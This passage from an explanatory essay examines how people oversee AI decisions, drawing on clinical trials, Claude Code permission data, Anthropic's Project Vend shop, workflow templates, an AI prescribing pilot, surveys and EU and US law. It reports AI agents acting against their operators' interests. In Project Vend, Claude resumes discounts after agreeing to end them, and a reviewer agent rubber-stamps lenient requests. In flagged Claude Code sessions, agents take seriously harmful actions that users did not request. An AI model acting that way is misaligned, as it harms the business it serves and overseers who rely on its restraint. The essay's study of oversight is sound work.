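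The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to red warnings. A panel reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 72%. These figures suggest that clinicians relied too little on the advice, though the panel may have overestimated the problem because it worked from written records. In Nigeria, people who read records rated the advice more favourably than physicians who had seen the patients. Clinicians may also have good reasons for ignoring a warning that they never write down. None of the studies in either country tested the model alone as a baseline, so they can't show whether the clinics should have given it more authority.

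### Approving 97% of requests

Usage data from coding agents cover far more decisions than any trial, but they lack a control group. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

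That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Suppose two programmers each receive 100 requests, three of them dangerous, and each approves 97. One rejects exactly the three dangerous requests. The other rejects three at random and almost certainly approves at least two dangerous ones. Only the first is judging the requests, but their approval rates are the same, so a company also needs to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

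Other evidence suggests that many users resemble the second programmer. In a test Anthropic commissioned, an automatic checker stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. In ordinary use, a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. The number of requests probably explains a lot of this. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds a day, and a separate Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

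When Claude Code instead presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39% of plans. Users see a plan before the work begins and judge whether the agent has understood what they want, which they know better than anyone. To answer a permission request, they may have to judge whether a long technical command is safe, which they may not know. The same person can therefore make a real decision about the plan but approve the commands as little more than a formality.

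Experience also changes how people oversee the agent. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), republished by The Greek Courier. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

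Experienced users seem to move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. In Baum and Laux's terms, they change from a gate to a switch. Part of the increase in interruptions may be automatic, because users who no longer receive permission requests have to interrupt to stop an action. The experienced group also contains only people who kept using the product, and they may have been different from the start. Most importantly, an interruption shows only that the user was paying attention at that moment, not that she noticed the worst mistake or noticed it in time, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

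Anthropic concluded from the earlier data that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and in August 2026 it changed the default. A separate automatic check now lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The user still sets the task and can interrupt, but the automatic check now decides in her place whether most individual actions go ahead.

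Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The comparison is observational, since users chose their own settings, and it leaves out sessions that the system didn't flag. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic published the figures to support its own product change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

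Suppose a manager approves 97% of 4,000 orders and rejects the other 120. Her company's records will contain 4,000 human decisions, but they won't show whether she had a reason for choosing those 120. The company could test this by occasionally inserting an absurd order, such as 10,000 bottles of sunscreen, and blocking it from reaching the supplier. If she approves it, she isn't acting as a safeguard.

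### A shop that Claude ran

*Project Vend*, a case report by Anthropic, describes one small business, a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves and did other physical work at the model's request. The model was therefore a controller, and people occasionally advised it.

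The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

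In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and customers. New procedures also required them to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic gave much of the credit to the procedures, but the models and tools changed too, so the case can't show how much each contributed.

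Anthropic also added a second Claude agent as chief executive, to keep the first one disciplined. The second agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Review by a model can evidently become a formality too, particularly if the reviewer shares the habits of the model it reviews. People still supplied knowledge that neither agent used. The agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

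### Where designers put people

Few businesses let a model run a whole shop, but many let one send an email or update a database. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analyses 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform where people connect models to other software with little programming. For each template, it traces whether the model's output could reach an outside service and what came between the two.

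| What happens to the model's output | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| It passes through rules or checks, then triggers an action | 41.8% |
| It triggers an action directly | 26.5% |
| It triggers no outside action, as when the model only drafts or summarises | 22.7% |
| A person approves it on at least one path to an action | 2.8% |
| The researchers could not trace it | 6.2% |

Approval steps are clearly rare, but the table overstates how often models make the decisions because it counts sending a message to Slack, a workplace chat service, as an action. A template that posts a suggested sunscreen order to the manager's Slack therefore falls in one of the first two rows, even though she decides what to buy. Tang and colleagues also looked only for explicit approval steps, so they would miss a manager who checks a spreadsheet every evening.

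Other features of the method understate the models' freedom. A template counts as having human approval if one path includes it, even when another path lets the model act alone. The rules in the largest group may also check very little. For example, a rule that sends complaints to one address and praise to another doesn't test whether the model sorted them correctly. Only 684 templates, or 11%, had error handling that the researchers could trace to a model's output, and much of it only retried or continued despite the error.

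These data describe how the templates are designed. Many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations, and a company may add or remove an approval step before using one. The templates show what a small business without its own policy is likely to copy.

Two of the templates have more careful checks. In one, a model improves a text, and a person receives it by Slack or email and approves or rejects it. If nobody answers, the request goes to a manager and the text stays unpublished. In the other, a model reads scanned invoices. Ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares each invoice with the company's records, and a person sees only the ambiguous ones. This selective automation doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But if the model misreads an amount as another plausible one, the invoice could still go through, because the code doesn't compare the result with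 the original document.

An approval step is most valuable when the person knows something the model doesn't. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) gives an example from the Chinese technology company Tencent, where an agent helps maintain the systems that recommend products to customers. When one of these systems fails during training, a language model reads the error logs and proposes new settings. Training doesn't restart until an operator approves the new settings, rejects them or enters others.

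Ao and colleagues kept the operator partly because some of the model's diagnoses were sensible on their own terms but broke business limits it had no information about. Operators also based decisions on things that nobody had recorded for the agent, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. But the agent sometimes had information the operators lacked. It compared the settings with the live system's behavior and found one product whose actual weight was 67 times lower than the value the operators could see.

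Tencent's design also makes careless approval harder by disabling the approve button when the model's confidence is below 0.4, so the operator has to write the settings herself. This helps when the model's confidence score reflects its uncertainty, but not when the model has no information about the campaign.

This is a case report, and the test of the approval step was very small. Two test accounts started 16 runs in eight days. Nine runs finished, and one stalled because the tester never answered the approval request. Ao and colleagues did not measure how often operators approved suggestions or whether the operators' decisions were better than the model's. They give good reasons to keep a person involved but do not show how much this improves the results. They estimate that review takes 40 to 80 hours a month for a business line.

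### Handing over prescriptions in stages

Utah has published a timetable for moving a model from advisor towards controller. In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions". The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

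For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, the physician reviews prescriptions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample. These later reviews can correct a prescription the patient already has or improve future ones, but they can't prevent the first dose.

The schedule measures how often a physician objects to the system's prescriptions. That should reveal common mistakes quickly. A simple calculation shows that rare ones would take longer to find, assuming that mistakes occur independently and that the physician catches every one.

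| How often the system makes a serious mistake | Chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients | Chance of seeing none in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 patient in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

A system that seriously harms one patient in 200 would therefore probably get through the approval stage with a perfect record. Rarer problems could take a long time to show up in the later sample. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear about once a year. This may be an acceptable risk for mild acne creams, but 100 patients would be far too few for stronger drugs.

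The physician may not catch every mistake either. After 80 sensible prescriptions for the same few creams, the physician will probably check the 81st less carefully than the first. A low rate of objections could then mean that the system is good or that the physician has stopped looking closely. To find out which, Utah could have the physician choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice, or insert a few test cases with a known mistake.

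The Nigerian study also suggests that a prescription can look right in the record and still be wrong for the patient, who may have a different skin condition or may not have mentioned that she is pregnant. Acne treatments take weeks to work, so the system could reach its 100th patient, and perhaps its 500th, before anyone knows whether the first ones got better. Following up with patients, or having a physician examine a random few in person, would directly test whether the prescriptions were right for them.

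The stages, as Becker's describes them, depend on the number of patients, not the version of the model. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient and Utah didn't restart the count, the weekly sample would be the physician's only check on a new model that hadn't gone through the earlier stages.

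## What people want and what the law requires

Besides results, the choice of arrangement can depend on what staff and customers think a model should do. The law sometimes limits the choice too, as with Utah's acne prescriptions.

### Handing over the work but not the decision

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. The survey described 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, five in each of nine areas of life, from booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, giving 2,601 judgements.

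The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents answered "the entire amount" 15.0% of the time and "none" 16.0% of the time. They wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health. They were divided on personal finance, where 17.0% wanted the AI to do everything and 18.7% wanted it to do nothing.

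People also rated how much collaboration between themselves and the AI each task would need. After adjustment for trust in the AI and other factors, those who saw a greater need for collaboration did not want less automation, which suggests that the two aren't opposites. One more point on the five-point collaboration scale was associated with a change of only 0.01 points in desired automation (95% interval −0.03 to 0.05), while one more point of trust was associated with an increase of 0.47. A shop manager, for example, can want the model to work out all 4,000 orders and still want to discuss the unusual ones.

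The adjustment makes the collaboration result a little less striking. It also controlled for how much people wanted the AI to lead, so it would hide any tendency for people who want collaboration to want less AI leadership and therefore less automation.

Anyone who wanted at least some automation could describe how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% described the AI carrying out the task, 66.2% described it helping or advising, and 25.6% described both. One person wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming one.

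Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and say that participants often favoured it. But participants explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers, or about 190. The question didn't mention approval, so those who left it out may have taken it for granted or not cared. The answers show that some people would hand over the work while keeping authority over the steps that matter most, but not how many.

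### How much involvement workers want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers were asked how much they wanted an AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely. Their average answer was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media.

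Another question used the study's Human Agency Scale, which runs from no human involvement to constant involvement.

| Level | Definition in the study | Answer that workers could choose |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best | Limited collaboration needed |
| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and outperform either alone | Moderate collaboration needed |
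| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration needed |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration needed |

H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers chose a higher level than the experts considered necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the same level on 26.9%. The experts rated what AI could do in early 2025, so the gap is probably wider now. The figures for single tasks are rough because, on average, at most about eight workers rated each one.

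Shao and colleagues treat these answers as the level of involvement that workers want. However, workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is partly a prediction about performance. The definition of H3 also includes complementarity, but workers who ticked "moderate collaboration" didn't claim that a person and the model together would beat the model alone.

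The scale also doesn't record who decides. One worker might brief an agent at length and let it send the finished report to a client, while another might rewrite half of the agent's draft and send it herself. Both could reasonably answer "moderate", although the agent is a controller for the first worker and an advisor for the second. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) asked workers and AI developers almost the same question, so its comparison of the two groups has the same ambiguity.

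### Why preferences don't settle the question

Neither survey measured how well any arrangement worked. Participants in Wheeler and colleagues' study judged imaginary agents, and trusted a person and an AI working together (3.43 out of 5) more than an AI alone (3.02). In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, however, human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. People can also misjudge a real system they have used, as the Nigerian health workers' enthusiasm for the model's advice showed.

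What people say they want may not match what they do. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot in a sample from around the start of 2025. Shao and colleagues see this as a sign of unmet need, though these occupations may employ few people. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) adds that workers say in surveys what they would like AI to do, but when they have a real system they must accept the authority and responsibilities that come with it.

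Preferences still matter for reasons other than accuracy. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. If the shop manager enjoys choosing stock, they might quit if a controller takes over the ordering, even if it orders slightly better.

Both surveys asked people about tasks they might choose to hand over to a model. Neither asked how people feel when somebody else uses a model to decide whether they get a loan or a job, and European law is mainly concerned with decisions of that kind.

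### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This can include rejecting a job applicant. The shop can freely automate an order for sunscreen because it isn't a decision about a person.

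Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. (The GDPR calls the organisation responsible for the data the "controller", which has nothing to do with a model acting as a controller.)

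Article 22 can cover an advisor even when a person makes the final decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled this way for one kind of advisor in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she said was wrong. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

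The court reasoned in three steps:

- "Decision" is a broad term that can include the calculation of a score.
- SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
- The score affected the woman significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The score was therefore itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, people would lose their protection. Since SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision, it wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court still had to consider whether national law provided a valid exception, so the ruling didn't ban scoring outright.

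The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. An overall acceptance rate isn't enough to establish how they used them. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications, and a model recommends refusing 100 of them.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals that staff accept | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
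| Recommended approvals that staff accept | 850 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| All recommendations that staff accept | 95% | 96% |

Staff at Bank B follow the model's recommendations slightly more often overall, but they give loans to 40 people despite a recommendation to refuse. At Bank A, a recommendation to refuse always leads to a refusal, so Bank A looks more like the banks in the SCHUFA case.

The judgment concerned a score that one company calculated and another used, and the court stressed this division when it described the gap in protection. It is less clear how the reasoning applies to a bank that uses its own model. But a token reviewer is unlikely to help such a bank, because European guidance already treats a decision as automated if a person rubber-stamps it, as Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains.

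### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, particularly when it gives recommendations.

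These rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them in an amending law called the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

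Article 14 generally leaves open whether a person must approve each decision. Depending on the risk, it might be enough for a person to be able to interrupt the controller. But with remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

A model that only advises can still be high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, classification under the draft depends on what a system is for, regardless of human involvement. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person makes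 the final decision.

Some minor tools can fall outside the category. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, lists the conditions, which include performing a narrow procedural task or improving work that a person has already finished. If the shop receives 200 applications for a job, a model that puts them into the same format could probably qualify for this exception, but one that ranks the applicants probably couldn't.

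A harder case is a tool that its maker describes as preparatory but staff treat as decisive. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* reports that, under the draft guidelines, how people actually make decisions matters, including whether they systematically rely on the AI's output. It is unclear how much weight this will carry against the maker's stated purpose, and the final guidelines could change the answer.

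### A decision reserved for doctors

Some American states reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024, covers health insurers that use software to review requests for treatment. The software may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances.

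Washington State has a looser rule for government agencies that use facial recognition in decisions with serious consequences. It requires "meaningful human review" by someone with training and the authority to change the decision, but that person needn't belong to a particular profession.

The three main laws would treat an advisor that people nearly always follow quite differently.

| Law | What the classification depends on | An advisor that people nearly always follow |
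|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether the output plays a determining role in a decision that significantly affects someone | The output may itself be an automated decision, which needs an exception and safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly what the system is for | High-risk if it is for a use such as ranking job applicants, however often people follow it; people must be able to override it |
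| California's act | Whether a qualified professional decides on medical necessity | Lawful if the professional considers each patient's case; a signature without any review probably breaks the law |

The GDPR's approach could lead a bank to encourage staff to overrule its model now and then, to show that the model doesn't determine the outcome. If staff have no good reason to overrule it, the decisions get worse and applicants gain nothing. Records of why staff disagreed, and of what information they had that the model lacked, would be much better evidence than a lower rate of accepting the model's recommendations.

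### The case for keeping the last word with people

One argument for leaving the final decision to a person is accountability. A doctor, unlike a model, can lose her licence for signing a harmful prescription, and that risk gives her a reason to check it. This fits the theory of Athey and colleagues, in which people make more effort when they have authority. But the argument assumes that she has the time and information to make a real decision.

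People should also be able to contest a decision. The woman in the SCHUFA case believed some of the data about her was wrong, and an applicant may have an explanation that doesn't fit any box on the form. This is a good argument for letting a person reconsider disputed cases, but a weaker one for having a person approve every case, because an appeal comes after the first decision. The GDPR's exceptions similarly let an organisation automate a decision as long as the person affected can ask for human intervention.

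People also know things the model doesn't, such as the road closure or the campaign that Tencent's operators were expecting. How much this matters depends on the job and on whether someone could give the model that information.

A more general argument for caution is that people may lose the skills they need to take control back from a model. This applies even when the model currently makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on industrial control rooms, pointed out that automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, while depriving them of the practice they need to do it well. A shop can turn an advisor into a controller overnight, but turning it back is much harder if, after three years, nobody there remembers how to plan an order.

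However, making the final decision doesn't by itself preserve those skills. A manager who approves 4,000 recommendations every Monday gets little practice at forecasting. To keep her skills, she would have to work out some orders herself before seeing the model's answer, and she could do that equally well if the model were a controller.

### The case against requiring it

Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and identified two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. The agency and the company that sold the system can then blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

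The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green's practical reason for the first flaw, which is that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and "have many cases to review". If the shop manager spent ten seconds on each of her 4,000 orders, she would need more than 11 hours.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that human review has become the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to new state laws. Spatola questions the assumption behind it, that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output.

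Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, suddenly had to take over and lost control of the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although the automation had helped create the situation.

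Holding a person accountable for a mistake is fair only if she could have prevented it. If a company gives its manager only ten seconds to review each order, the company should answer for the bad orders, even if the manager's name is on them.

Human control can also make decisions worse, as it did when people using strong models did worse work than the models did alone. In medicine or lending, much of the harm from worse decisions falls on the patient or applicant. Some patients and applicants might still prefer a slightly less accurate decision from someone they can argue with, but they weren't asked in the surveys, and the organisation shouldn't assume that they do.

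### Making oversight prove itself

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency rather than simply removing the reviewer, which would leave the algorithm's flaws in place. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

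The evidence against human oversight is mixed. Some reviewers help, as players in the stock game did when they improved on the model's orders, but others don't. This is a reason to test oversight. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene but sets no minimum number of mistakes they must catch, so a system could have a clear warning and a working override button while its users approve everything.

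To test whether its staff improve more decisions than they make worse, a bank could have them review old loan applications with known outcomes, including some with deliberately bad recommendations. It should also check who benefits, since staff might improve the average while giving second chances mainly to applicants who resemble them. As with bail decisions, the old files don't show whether the people the bank turned down would have repaid.

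A small organisation may not be able to afford a convincing test of this kind. Staff may be more careful when they know someone is testing them, and less careful after a year of good recommendations, so the bank would need to repeat the test during ordinary work. A private company doesn't need public approval for its models, so only the first half of Green's proposal applies easily to the shop.

If the staff fail the test, the bank can give them more time and better information, limit the model to decisions it makes well on its own, or stop using it. Stopping requires people who can still assess a loan without the model, so the bank should run the test before it lets those people go.
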